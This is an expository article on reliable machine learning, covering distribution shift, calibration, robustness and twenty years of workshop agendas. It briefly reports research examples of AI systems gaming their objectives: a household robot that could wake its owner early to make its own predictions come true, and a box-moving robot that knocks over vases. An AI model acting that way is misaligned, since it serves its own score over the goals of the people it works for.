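# Reliable machine learning as a research agenda: distribution shift, overconfidence and the role of joint academic and industry workshops

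## What it means for a machine learning system to be reliable

Reliable machine learning is the study of when a system that performed well in testing will keep performing well in use, and whether the system can signal when it will not. The field takes its mathematics mostly from statistics and its name from reliability engineering, which studies how often machines fail and how to make them fail less.

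A machine learning model is a function that turns inputs into outputs, such as a photograph into the name of an animal. Instead of writing the function by hand, developers collect examples with known answers, and an algorithm adjusts the function's numerical settings until its outputs closely match those answers. Before this training starts, the developers set some of the examples aside as a test set, which they use afterwards to score the model. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. A test set that many groups share is a benchmark, and according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), benchmarks have grown from an aid to funding decisions into the dominant way of evaluating models. On MNIST, an old benchmark of handwritten digits, current methods score about 99.87%. That score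 doesn't show how well the same models would read a house number on a rain-smeared envelope, which is the kind of problem studied in reliability research.

### What a test score guarantees

Statisticians measure errors with a loss, a number for how bad an output is given the true answer. The simplest is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The risk of a model f is its expected loss, R(f) = E[loss(f(X), Y)], where X is an input, Y is its true outcome, and E is the average over all possible pairs of X and Y, weighted by their probability under the underlying distribution. With the zero-one loss, the risk is the error rate.

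*Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) points out that nobody can compute the risk, because nobody knows the distribution. Developers can compute the empirical risk, which is the average loss on the n examples they have. On the training examples, this average understates the risk because the algorithm chose the settings that made it small. Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) defines the "generalization gap" as the risk minus the empirical risk. Held-out examples solve that problem, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, bounds the error that remains. If the model stays fixed during the test, the probability that its measured accuracy on n held-out examples differs from its true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). With 10,000 test cases, the chance of a difference of more than two percentage points is below one in a thousand.

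That guarantee is strong, but it assumes that the test cases are independent draws from the same distribution as the cases the model will be used on (the "i.i.d." assumption, for independent and identically distributed). Hardt and Recht illustrate how hard this is to satisfy with a survey of American voters, some of whom will not answer the phone or will decline to take part. Populations also change over time, and for some, such as all the sentences people speak in English, it is unclear what a random sample would be. In their textbook, Hardt and Recht then set these difficulties aside, as learning theorists usually do, to study what remains hard with a perfect sample. Much of reliability research deals with these difficulties.

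The training distribution is the process that produced the data the model learned from, and the deployment distribution is the process that produces the data it receives in use. Any difference between them is a distribution shift. Under a shift, Hoeffding's inequality still holds for the training distribution, but it gives no guarantee about the deployment distribution, which is the one that matters to users.

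Suppose a company runs a service that transcribes spoken requests. Nine in ten requests come from quiet rooms, where the model gets 99% right. The rest come from moving cars, where it gets 59% right. The test set has the same mix, so the model's test accuracy is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 59% = 95%. More commuters then start using the service, until half of all requests come from cars. With the same model, accuracy falls to 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 59% = 79%, and the error rate rises from 5% to 21%.

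If w is the share of requests from cars, the risk is 0.01 + 0.40w. The developers could have worked out this formula before launch if they had recorded where each test request came from. Collecting a million more test requests in the old proportions would only have confirmed the 95% figure more precisely.

### Reliability and its neighbours

Engineers define reliability relative to stated conditions. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the US standards agency's risk framework, adopts the definition in an international standard, under which a reliable item performs as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Makers of image classifiers, unlike makers of pumps, usually cannot list those conditions, so machine learning researchers have broadened the definition. *Plex* (Tran, Liu et al., 2022), a study from Google and Oxford, calls a model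 reliable if it keeps working well in whatever settings it encounters in the real world. This definition is too broad for any model to meet, since no model works in every setting.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) offers a more usable standard. It considers a model that is trained on one distribution, p₀, and then used on a different one, p*. The model should often perform well on p*, and it should detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. The paper's example of failure is a speech system trained on clean recordings that performs very poorly on noisy ones, yet is often highly confident in its mistakes.

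Combining the engineers' conditions with this standard gives a working definition. A system is reliable over a stated range of conditions if it performs as required often enough to be worth having and gives a usable signal whenever it does not. The requirement to perform often enough excludes a system that raises the alarm at every input.

Reliability in this sense differs from average accuracy, as the transcription service shows. A rival model that got 85% of requests right in both quiet rooms and cars would score ten points lower on the benchmark. It would be more accurate overall once cars made up more than 35% of requests, and its users would not notice the change in the mix because its accuracy would stay at 85%.

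Robustness means keeping performance when conditions depart from those of training. In *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023) measure it as accuracy after a shift divided by accuracy before. A coin toss scores a perfect 1 on this measure for any yes-or-no question because it is always right half the time, so a perfectly robust system can be useless. A system can also be reliable without being robust. In a summary of the study for lay readers, Corso (2023) gives the example of a driving model that knows only city streets and meets extreme weather or a broken sensor. If the model recognizes that it cannot handle the situation and the car pulls over, it has not been robust to the change in conditions, but a passenger could still call it reliable.

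Safety is a property of the whole system and of its effects on the world. Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* examines five losses and finds that in most of them the components did what their specifications required. The Ariane 5 rocket reused guidance software from its predecessor, Ariane 4. On the rocket's first flight, in 1996, the main guidance computer received an input value its designers had not expected and shut down, as they had designed it to. The backup received the same value and also shut down, and the rocket broke up. Redundancy is a standard way to improve reliability, but it gave no protection here because both computers had the same design. Mars Polar Lander was probably lost in a similar way. Its leg sensors were known to give a brief false signal as the legs unfolded, but the software requirements did not mention this. The software most likely treated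 the signal as touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

Organizations can be reliable but unsafe too. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue that employees whose job is to meet a launch date can do it very reliably while compromising safety. A machine learning system can do the same if it has the wrong objective. Amodei and colleagues describe a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box and will probably knock over any vase in its path. If that robot moved the box more reliably, it would break more vases. A robot that freezes halfway across the room is unreliable but doesn't endanger the vase.

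Trustworthiness is broader than reliability. NIST lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system, including privacy, fairness and accountability. It treats "valid and reliable" as the base for the others, so under its scheme a system must be reliable to be trustworthy. Reliability is not sufficient, however. A loan model that is accurate in every region and flags its uncertain cases could still leak applicants' records, which would make it untrustworthy.

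### Three lists of ingredients

The working definition doesn't specify what a tester should measure, and researchers have proposed different lists. The organizers of the 2016 NIPS workshop *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* named four aspects of reliability: robustness, awareness (that something has changed or that the system's confidence may be wrong), adaptation to new situations or objectives, and monitoring that lets people meaningfully track the system.

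Tran and colleagues divide reliability into three parts: uncertainty, robust generalization and adaptation. They test these with ten types of task on 40 datasets. In one type, the model may pass cases it is unsure about to a person. Another tests whether a model trained only on dog breeds detects that a coyote is none of them. Adaptation covers learning from a handful of new examples, down to one per category. Tran and colleagues also require a single model to do well on all the tasks without being tuned for each one, because earlier methods often improved results on one task but worsened them on others.

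Corso and colleagues chose five properties based on government rules and guidance on AI, and scored each from 0 to 1. The properties are accuracy on the training distribution, robustness to shift, resistance to deliberate attack, calibration (whether answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time) and detection of out-of-distribution inputs, which the training distribution would rarely or never produce.

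| Concern | NIPS workshop | Tran and colleagues | Corso and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a shift | not listed | robust generalization | scored |
| Accuracy after a natural shift | robustness | robust generalization | scored |
| Deliberate attack | robustness | not listed | scored |
| Honest confidence | awareness | uncertainty | scored |
| Unfamiliar inputs | awareness | uncertainty | scored |
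| Passing cases to a person | not listed | uncertainty | not scored |
| Learning from new data | adaptation | adaptation | not scored |
| Human oversight in use | monitoring | not listed | not scored |

The gaps follow from each list's purpose. The workshop's list set out a research programme, so it could include monitoring without saying how to measure it. The criteria in the two later lists had to be measurable on stored datasets, which have no operators and no new data arriving over time. Corso and colleagues left out systems that keep learning after release because a tester would have to reassess such a system after every change or have guarantees about the process of change itself. They acknowledge that their scores also omit fairness, interpretability and privacy.

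All three lists omit the "given time interval" in the engineers' definition. None covers how long a system runs between failures, or whether it gives the same result when run twice. This matters little for a photo classifier but a good deal for an agent, a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps.

### One property or several

If the items on these lists rose and fell together, a tester could measure one and infer the rest. Corso and colleagues checked this on 234 image models from earlier work and 287 that they trained themselves. The models did three tasks, each with a real distribution shift between the training and test data. The first was to identify animals in pictures from wildlife cameras, with different cameras in training and testing. The second was to classify land use in satellite images, with test images from later years. The third was to detect cancer in tissue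 slides from a hospital absent from the training data.

They then computed R² for each pair of properties, the share of the variation in one score explained by a linear relation with the other. Most values were below 0.2. The clearest exception was that models more robust to shift also tended to be better calibrated, on all three datasets. Accuracy and resistance to attack had a weak negative correlation. This evidence suggests that reliability consists of several largely separate properties, and that measuring one usually reveals little about the others.

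The *Plex* results suggest the opposite. Tran and colleagues compared their vision models' loss in pretraining (the initial training on a huge general collection of images) with the models' scores on reliability tasks. Lower loss went with higher scores, with correlations of 0.97 for robustness, 0.98 for adaptation and 0.76 for uncertainty. Calibration was the exception when they looked at individual tasks. Otherwise, the pretraining loss, which is known before a model is adapted to a particular job, predicted most of what they meant by reliability.

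The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the two groups processed their data differently. Corso and colleagues grouped their models by technique and subtracted each group's average before computing any correlation. If fine-tuning (further training of a pretrained model on the task at hand) improves several properties together, the subtraction removes that shared improvement. Their robustness score also divides out a model's accuracy before the shift. In their raw figures for the wildlife and satellite models, accuracy after the shift does rise linearly with accuracy before it. Tran and colleagues removed neither effect, and compared models that differed greatly in size and pretraining data.

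A better base model tends to improve most reliability properties, but among models built in the same way, one property is a poor predictor of another. Two versions of a product are usually built in the same way, so a developer choosing between them has to measure each property separately.

Experiments with specific techniques support this reading. Combining several models into an ensemble improved every score except the one for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities, usually improved calibration. It cannot change accuracy, because the top-scoring answer stays the same. Training on attacked images made models much harder to attack, but on the wildlife data it always reduced accuracy and robustness to shift.

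Combining several scores into one is difficult because an average can hide a failure in one of them. Corso and colleagues average their five scores with equal weights, while warning that the result is not comprehensive. A model with four perfect scores and a zero for resistance to attack would still get 0.8. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) instead proposes multiplying how well a model handles new cases by how steadily it behaves near each case, with every result weighted by how often such cases arise in operation. A zero in either factor then gives a zero overall. The weighting also works for the transcription service, provided someone knows the real share of requests from cars.

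Multiplying a system's scores on the different aspects of reliability is closer to how people use the word, since strength in one aspect rarely makes up for collapse in another. Keeping the scores separate and setting a minimum for each is better still, but choosing those minimums requires knowledge of the job that no general benchmark contains. Aviation rules can require a failure rate as low as one in a billion per hour. Some medical settings tolerate a much higher rate, because going without the system is also risky.

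## What the workshops have covered from 2006 to 2026

The NIPS list of four aspects of reliability came from a conference workshop, a one-day meeting on a single theme. Workshops take place alongside the big machine learning conferences: NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems, abbreviated NIPS until 2018), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). A few researchers propose the theme, invite speakers and publish a call for papers. ICML's *2nd Workshop on Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* in July 2025 had six invited talks of 40 minutes, six shorter talks on submitted papers, and two poster sessions, where authors stand beside a summary of their work and answer questions. Many workshops also include a panel discussion.

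Workshop papers are usually non-archival, meaning they don't enter the conference's official proceedings, so authors can publish the same work elsewhere. The organizers of the workshop described in ICML (2025) also welcomed unfinished research, papers still under review and four-page position papers. Workshop programmes are therefore a good record of what worried researchers in a given year, but not of what they had established.

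### From changed frequencies to systems in the wild

The December 2006 NeurIPS workshop *Learning when test and training inputs have different distributions* dealt with one kind of shift, covariate shift. The organizers assumed that p(x), how often each input x occurs, differs between training and use, while p(y|x), the probability of outcome y given x, stays the same. The growing share of requests from cars in the transcription example is a covariate shift. The organizers gave experimental design as an example. A chemist, for instance, may test mixtures spread evenly over the whole range, while the factory that uses the resulting model makes nearly all its mixtures in one corner of that range.

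The organizers asked when it helps to correct for the difference between training inputs and inputs in use, and how best to do it. A model that has learned p(y|x) correctly for every input needs no correction. The best-known correction, importance weighting, gives a training example more influence if inputs like it will be common in use.

Ten years later, the organizers of "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild" dropped the assumption that only the input frequencies change. *CfP* (Steinhardt, 2016), the call for papers for the workshop's first edition at ICML, asked how anyone can be confident that a system will keep performing well when its inputs are new or come from an adversary. It covered changes in the relation between input and outcome, as well as cases where training and deployment inputs do not overlap at all. Importance weighting fails in those cases because no training example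 resembles the new inputs. The call also raised two questions that came up repeatedly in later workshops: what to do when a system's own behaviour affects the data it learns from, and how people can monitor a large system well enough to judge whether it still works. The six organizers came from Stanford, Oregon State, Cambridge and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies long-term risks from AI.

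Jacob Steinhardt, who sent out the call for papers, also co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which appeared in the same month as the workshop. Robustness to distributional shift is one of the paper's five problems. Amodei and colleagues' running example is an office-cleaning robot, whose learned habits could be dangerous on a factory floor, and they worried most about "silent and unpredictable bad decisions". Three of the other problems concern objectives that designers get wrong or find impractical to check often. The workshop overlapped with these too, since its call asked how an autonomous agent should act when it is uncertain about its loss function.

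That mixture continued at the NIPS edition in December 2016. The invited talks included Zinkevich's *Rules for Reliable Machine Learning* (2016) and Dragan's *Learning Reliable Objectives* (2016). In their description for NIPS, the organizers wrote of strengthening reliability engineering for machine learning, while a co-sponsor, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, described the workshop's 29 papers as work in AI safety.

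The organizers of the 2017 ICML edition kept robustness, awareness and adaptation as headings and treated monitoring as part of a broader concern with human factors. That December, the Aligned AI workshop at NIPS was devoted to long-term questions. The Future of Life Institute's *Deep Safety* (2017) describes it as a more long-term version of Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild.

The two communities met again in New Orleans in May 2019, at the Safe ML workshop at ICLR. Krakovna (2019), in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*, says that bringing them together was one of the organizers' main goals. The organizers divided the subject into specification (defining what a system is for), robustness (designing it to withstand disturbances) and assurance (monitoring and controlling it). Of the 35 accepted papers, 14 were about adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a model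 fail. Five were about long-term safety and five about interpretability, while monitoring does not appear in the tally. Krakovna attributes this imbalance to the submissions, since half of those on near-term safety were about adversarial examples. The call for papers therefore shows what the organizers wanted more than what researchers were working on.

One of the long-term papers took up the 2016 question about systems that affect their own data. Krakovna's summary gives the example of a household robot that predicts whether its owner will want coffee. The robot could make the task easier by waking the owner early, which would raise its accuracy by shifting its own deployment distribution. David Krueger and his co-authors produced this kind of behaviour in experiments and found a way to avoid it.

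### Confidence on unfamiliar inputs

*Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning*, a workshop series at ICML from 2019 to 2021, made overconfidence a central topic. All three calls for papers gave the example of a network that is trained to classify handwritten digits and may answer with high confidence when shown a picture of a cat. Such a network normally has to choose one of the ten digits because it has no "not a digit" option. The organizers wanted methods for detecting inputs like the cat picture, calibrating a network's confidence, and withstanding deliberate attacks and common image corruptions.

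The organizers extended this list every year. In 2020, ICML's *Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning Workshop (UDL)* added benchmarks for testing models under shift, and included changes of time, place and hardware among the shifts to study. The 2021 workshop added causal mechanisms, in the hope that a model that learns what produces an outcome will keep working when circumstances change.

More than 100 posters appeared in 2021, and roughly one title in six contains "out-of-distribution" or its abbreviation. Many others concern ensembles or Bayesian neural networks, which use a range of plausible settings instead of a single one. Several titles cast doubt on the field's own methods, such as *No True State-of-the-Art? OOD Detection Methods are Inconsistent across Datasets* and *Deep Ensemble Uncertainty Fails as Network Width Increases*. Two invited talks were about larger models. Dustin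 Tran, later the lead author of the *Plex* study, spoke on "Uncertainty Modeling from 50M to 1B". Alec Radford spoke about generalization and robustness in CLIP, a model OpenAI had trained on images paired with text from the web.

Companies also held their own meetings. *Frontiers in Machine Learning* (Nushi, Dietterich and colleagues, 2020), a session at a virtual Microsoft Research event, started from the observation that models keep improving on average but still fail in unexpected ways. It consisted of three talks and a panel, with no submitted papers. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State spoke on detecting anomalies, Ece Kamar of Microsoft on discovering a model's blind spots, and Suchi Saria of Johns Hopkins on putting safe and reliable machine learning into practice. The panel was to discuss which properties make one algorithm more dependable than another and which tools developers need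 to check reliability, a topic that rarely appears in the conference workshops' calls for papers.

Many of the speakers also spoke at the conferences or helped organize workshops there. Dietterich helped organize the 2016 workshop at ICML and the 2021 one on uncertainty. Saria spoke at NeurIPS in 2021. Kamar gave a talk with the same title, "AI in the Open World: Discovering Blind Spots of AI", at ICLR's *Robust and reliable machine learning in the real world* in May 2021.

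The organizers of that ICLR workshop asked whether principled research on robustness could better reflect real-world changes, and how to show that a system already in use is reliable. They also asked about law, which the earlier calls had not covered. The title of Kendra Albert's talk, "Panda v. Gibbon: Legal Liability for Adversarial ML Attacks", refers to a well-known picture of a panda that researchers altered imperceptibly until a classifier labeled it a gibbon. Curtis Northcutt presented work on label errors in the test sets of widely used benchmarks, which make test scores misleading even without distribution shift.

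### Shifts in hospitals, forests and dialects

The NeurIPS Workshop on Distribution Shifts, which ran from 2021 to 2023, concentrated on shifts that arise naturally, whereas most of the shifts in early robustness research were created by researchers, who added noise or attacked an image. In *Connecting Methods and Applications* (2021), the organizers, who came from six universities and Microsoft, gave the example of models that fail on patients from a different hospital or people from a different demographic group. They invited researchers in fields such as education and conservation to submit papers that described a shift without proposing a solution. They also considered existing benchmarks to underrepresent subpopulation shifts, in which the same groups appear in different proportions.

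Fifteen years after the first workshop, Masashi Sugiyama, one of its 2006 organizers, gave a talk on importance weighting, the standard remedy at that workshop. NeurIPS lists the talk as "Importance Weighting for Transfer Learning". The same programme included *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, a paper that addressed doubts about whether the method works on modern models. Interpolating classifiers fit every training example perfectly, as large neural networks often do.

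The following year's workshop accepted 96 papers and included speakers from well outside computer science (NeurIPS, 2022). Erin Hartman, a political scientist at Berkeley, spoke on external validity, or whether an experiment's result holds for other people and places. The linguist Alicia Wassink analysed the errors of speech recognition systems using sociolinguistics, the study of language in its social setting. Sara Beery spoke about mapping city trees. The choice of speakers suggests that the organizers thought researchers in other sciences already knew something about distribution shift under different names, which is plainly true of external validity.

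In ICML's *Principles of Distribution Shift (PODS)* (2022), the organizers of the July 2022 workshop wrote of a growing awareness that "distribution shift" can mean many things. They asked which kinds occur in the real world, and under which of them a model could hope to generalize. The second question is needed because no method can cope with every possible shift. If anything may change, past data are no guide to the future. The organizers also asked what hidden assumptions explain why some methods do well in experiments, and they invited critiques and opinion papers alongside new results. Dustin Tran and many of his *Plex* co-authors presented a paper at the workshop, according to the same source.

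The two approaches complement each other, because a collection of real cases doesn't show which method will work on the next case, and a neat definition may describe a shift that never happens. Of two related workshops that year, ICML's *Shift happens* (2022) collected new tests for image models from the research community, and NeurIPS's *Workshop on Robustness in Sequence Modeling* (2022) examined how well existing robustness methods work on sequential data.

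The third Distribution Shifts workshop (NeurIPS, 2023) focused on foundation models, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Adaptation adds another distribution to the earlier picture of one for training and one for deployment. The pretraining data come mostly from the web, the fine-tuning data come from a narrower source such as medical records, and the data encountered in deployment may match neither. The organizers noted that fine-tuned foundation models had the best results on several datasets in WILDS, a benchmark of real shifts, but still performed substantially worse with a shift than without one. They also cited evidence that fine-tuning can remove some of the robustness gained from pretraining.

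They also described training from human feedback, which developers use to make language models follow instructions, as an attempt to deal with a shift between pretraining and use. On that view, much of the work on alignment belongs to the study of distribution shift. One short talk was titled *Does CLIP's generalization performance mainly stem from high train-test similarity?* If the answer is yes, a model trained on much of the web may look robust only because its training data included pictures like those in the test, which would make the test a poor measure of robustness to shift.

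### Language models, unreliable data and drift

The organizers of the Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models workshops, which began at ICLR 2024, started from failures of language models. For the 2025 edition at ICML, they named prompt sensitivity (giving a different answer when someone rewords the question), lack of self-consistency, and hallucination (making things up). These failures can all occur without distribution shift, as when a model invents a fact in reply to an ordinary question.

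Some of the 2025 papers continued the older work, including *AbstentionBench: Reasoning LLMs Fail on Unanswerable Questions* and several on calibration. Others were about watermarks, automated phishing, or extracting copyrighted books from a model. Privacy, misuse and copyright are part of trustworthiness but mostly fall outside reliability. The organizers, who came from universities and Google DeepMind, had added "responsible" to the workshop's title, making reliability one concern among many.

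The NeurIPS workshop *Reliable ML from Unreliable Data*, held in San Diego in December 2025, had a narrower and more theoretical scope. The organizers, from Yale, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, asked how to build reliable systems when data are missing, corrupted or strategically manipulated. They grouped distribution shift with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot past its safety rules, and with users who game an algorithm. In all three cases, the data are not the random sample that a test score's guarantee depends on. For example, a loan applicant who learns what raises her score and rearranges her accounts to match is changing the model's inputs in response to the model itself.

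ICLR's *Catch, Adapt, and Operate*, a workshop on 26 April 2026, was about models under drift, meaning shift that happens while a system is running. Several of its organizers worked at RBC Borealis, the research institute of the Royal Bank of Canada. Others came from Amazon, Qualcomm, universities and a Brazilian government office. As ICLR (2026) explains, they arranged the programme under three themes:

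- Sensing drift: detecting a change early, with few false alarms.
- Responding to drift: adapting the model, or having it decline some cases, without catastrophic forgetting, which is the loss of old abilities as a model learns new ones.
- Operating at scale: doing all this in large production systems, with many data streams, running costs and rules to comply with.

Sensing and responding correspond closely to "awareness" and "adaptation" in the 2016 NIPS list. Operating at scale is mostly new. ICLR's *Call for papers* (2026) lists data logging, alerting and audit trails as topics, along with keeping a model fair to each group as the population changes. The organizers also created a "Lessons from Failures" track for methods that fell short and experiments that produced no useful results.

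| Year | Meeting | Organizers' institutions | Failures targeted | Typical methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | NeurIPS, differing inputs | not listed | inputs unlike the training sample | importance weighting |
| 2016–17 | ICML and NIPS, Reliable ML in the Wild | universities, non-profit | new or hostile inputs, wrong objectives | detecting change, cautious action, human monitoring |
| 2019 | ICLR, Safe ML | company, universities | attacks, misspecified goals | adversarial training, interpretability |
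| 2019–21 | ICML, Uncertainty and Robustness | companies, universities | confident errors on unfamiliar inputs | ensembles, Bayesian networks, detectors |
| 2020 | Microsoft Research session | company | unexpected failures, blind spots | anomaly detection, developer tools |
| 2021 | ICLR, real-world reliability | universities, company | real-world changes, attacks | verification, domain adaptation |
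| 2021–23 | NeurIPS, Distribution Shifts | universities, companies | new hospitals, places and groups | natural benchmarks, later fine-tuning |
| 2022 | ICML, Principles of Distribution Shift | universities, company | ill-defined shifts | theory, critique of benchmarks |
| 2025 | ICML, Reliable and Responsible | universities, company | hallucination, inconsistency, misuse | evaluation, steering, guardrails |
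| 2025 | NeurIPS, Unreliable Data | universities | missing, corrupted or gamed data | theory of robust learning |
| 2026 | ICLR, drift | companies, universities, government | decline during operation | monitoring, test-time adaptation |

The basic question of whether a system that did well on past data will do well on future data has hardly changed in twenty years. Ideas about when to deal with the problem have changed more. The standard remedy of 2006 is applied to the training data before release, while the drift workshop was mainly about monitoring and changing a system after release. The 2016 call already included monitoring, but it didn't become the main subject of one of these workshops until ten years later. Company involvement has followed no clear trend. No company researchers helped organize the first workshop of 2016 or the Unreliable Data workshop in 2025.

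### Old problems under new titles

By mid-2026, "distribution shift" had disappeared from the workshop titles at the two largest of these conferences, ICML and NeurIPS. *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* (Neu and Paquette, 2026) lists 43 titles, eight of which mention agents or agentic AI. NeurIPS (2026) has accepted 102 workshops, planned for 11 to 13 December 2026 in Sydney, Paris and Atlanta. More than 20 of their titles mention agents, five mention continual learning or adaptation, and four mention evaluation. "Uncertainty" appears in one title on each list.

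Among the meetings described above, only those from 2021 to 2023 had "distribution shift" in their titles. This is weaker evidence of a change than it seems, because the organizers of Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild and of Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning worked on the problem for years without naming it in their titles. The 2026 calls for papers are a better test of whether the old problems continue.

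ICML's *Statistical Frameworks for Uncertainty in Agentic Systems*, a July 2026 workshop in Seoul, most clearly continues the earlier workshops. Its call lists calibration, abstention, monitoring and distribution shift, which is close to the agenda of ten years earlier, but the object of study is now a chain of models, tools and subordinate agents. The organizers asked for guarantees that hold for a whole chain. If a system needs two components that are each right at least 95% of the time, both can be guaranteed to be right only 90% of the time, because their errors might never coincide. With ten such components, the guarantee falls to 50%.

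Another ICML call, *EIML2026@ICML* (Chau, 2026), still lists distribution shift, but as one of several signs of how hard it is to operate reliably with incomplete information. The others are adversarial manipulation, hallucination, catastrophic forgetting and misalignment.

The meaning of "adaptation" has changed somewhat since 2016, when it meant coping with changes in the environment. *Continual Adaptation at Scale*, a workshop at ICML 2026, also covers deliberately adding, removing or modifying a model's skills, which a developer might want to do even if the environment hadn't changed. A workshop on lifelong agents at ICLR 2026 still uses the older sense. Its organizers observed that agents do very well on static benchmarks but struggle to adapt to real environments that keep changing. The title of one workshop planned for December, *Foundations of LLM Post-Training in Changing Environments*,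 nearly describes distribution shift.

ICML's *Failure Modes in Agentic AI* (2026) argued that agents make the problem harder. It acknowledged the long history of robustness benchmarks and adversarial testing, then described a run of several hundred steps in which a bad assumption at step 3 causes errors at step 50. By step 200, the agent has been wrong for some time without detecting the error. In another example, an agent settles on an answer at step 12 and spends the rest of the run defending it.

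Some of these failures are familiar. The official abstract for ICML's *Failure Modes in Agentic AI (FMAI)* mentions brittle tool use "under interface shifts", as might happen when a website moves a button, and that is an ordinary distribution shift. An agent that defends its early answer is overconfident. The contamination of later steps resembles the coffee robot of 2019 more than the cat among the digits, because the agent's own mistake creates the unfamiliar situation it then has to handle. A tester who scores only the final answer can't see where the error began, so the organizers asked for diagnostics based on the trace, the full record of a run. They also asked for the smallest set-up that makes an agent fail in the same way every time, so that other groups could study the failure.

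The old phrase "in the wild" has returned in *Agentic AI in the Wild* (2025), the website for an April 2026 ICLR workshop on hallucination and reliable autonomy, and in *Agents in the Wild* (2026), an ICML workshop. The ICML organizers invited people from universities and industry to work towards reliable agents, but emphasized security more than the 2016 organizers had.

As with the 2019 Safe ML call, contributors may submit work on topics other than those these calls list. The ICLR drift workshop offers firmer evidence because it received 126 submissions on distribution shift, under a name close to its old one. Researchers have extended the subject to agents while continuing to study it elsewhere. Among the workshops planned for December, *Who Verifies the Agents? Toward Reliable Agent Development* is closest to the 2016 question of how people can tell for themselves whether a system still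 works.

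## Distribution shift and its kinds

A distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution p(x, y) and the deployment distribution q(x, y), which give the probability of each pair of an input x and an outcome y. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues proposed this definition in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (2012) after finding the same idea under at least six names, including "concept drift", "changing environments" and "fracture points".

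Because this definition covers changes as different as a new camera and a new law, researchers classify shifts by which part of the distribution has changed.

### Two ways to factor a distribution

Probability theory offers two ways to write the joint distribution as a product:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x) = p(y) · p(x|y)

The first product is how often each input occurs times the probability of each outcome given that input. The second is how often each outcome occurs times the probability of each input given that outcome.

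Covariate shift, the subject of the 2006 workshop, is a change in p(x) alone. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, found a case close to this in American census records. They trained a model on New Yorkers surveyed in 2010 to predict who had public health insurance. Its accuracy fell by 6.4 percentage points on New Yorkers surveyed in 2017, and they attributed only 13% of the fall to a change in how people's characteristics relate to their insurance.

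In label shift, p(y) changes and p(x|y) stays the same. Influenza is an approximate example. Many more patients have it in winter than in summer, but it causes much the same fever and cough in both seasons.

In concept shift, p(y|x) changes. Liu and colleagues trained a model on New York taxi records to predict whether a ride would take more than half an hour. Its accuracy was 16.1 points lower in Bogotá, and they attributed the whole drop to concept shift, meaning that rides that look the same in the records take different amounts of time in the two cities.

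Subpopulation shift needs a third variable, the group g that each case belongs to. The distribution is then a mixture, p(x, y) = Σ p(g) · p(x, y|g), in which only the group shares p(g) change. Real shifts are rarely of only one kind. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) study land use with satellite images. The mix of world regions differs between training and deployment, and the deployment images are also several years newer.

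| Kind | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | p(x) | p(y given x) |
| Label shift | p(y) | p(x given y) |
| Concept shift | p(y given x) | often nothing in particular |
| Subpopulation shift | p(g) | p(x, y given g) |

These kinds overlap. When flu becomes more common, a cough is more likely to mean flu, so p(y|x) changes too, and a label shift looks like a concept shift to anyone who writes the joint distribution as p(y|x)p(x). To avoid counting the same shift twice, Moreno-Torres and colleagues use that product only when the inputs cause the outcome, and covariate shift occurs only in these problems. They use p(x|y)p(y) when the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms, and label shift occurs only in these problems. They set aside cases in which both factors change at once because they believed these were rarer and, at the time, impossible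 to solve.

Researchers have not yet settled on a shared vocabulary for distribution shift. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) uses "concept shift" to include the appearance of new classes, such as a fox shown to a model trained only on cats and dogs. Other researchers would call the fox an out-of-distribution input.

### A medical test under label shift

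Suppose a test detects 90% of ill patients (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of healthy ones (its specificity). Both figures describe p(x|y), so a pure label shift doesn't affect them.

At a specialist clinic, 10% of patients are ill. Out of 10,000 patients, a diagnostic test flags 900 of the 1,000 who are ill and 450 of the 9,000 who are healthy, so 67% of its positive results are correct. A health service then offers the test to the general population, where 1% are ill. Out of 10,000 people, it now flags 90 of the 100 who are ill and 495 of the 9,900 who are healthy, so only 15% of its positive results are correct.

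Accuracy rises slightly, from 94.5% to 94.95%, so someone who tracked only accuracy would miss that a positive result had become much less likely to be correct.

The correction is easy if the new rate of illness is known. At the clinic, the odds that a flagged patient was ill were 900:450, or 2:1. The odds of illness before testing have fallen by a factor of 11, from 1:9 to 1:99, so the odds after a positive result fall by the same factor, to 2:11, which matches the 90 and 495 above.

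Under label shift, the health service can work out the new rate of illness without diagnosing anyone. If a share r of people are ill, the test flags 0.90r + 0.05(1 − r) of them. It flagged 5.85%, so r is 1%. But this calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the test's error rates have not changed. If specificity in the general population were 94% instead of 95%, the test would flag 6.84%, and the same formula would put the rate of illness at about 2.2%, more than twice the true figure.

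### Importance weighting for covariate shift

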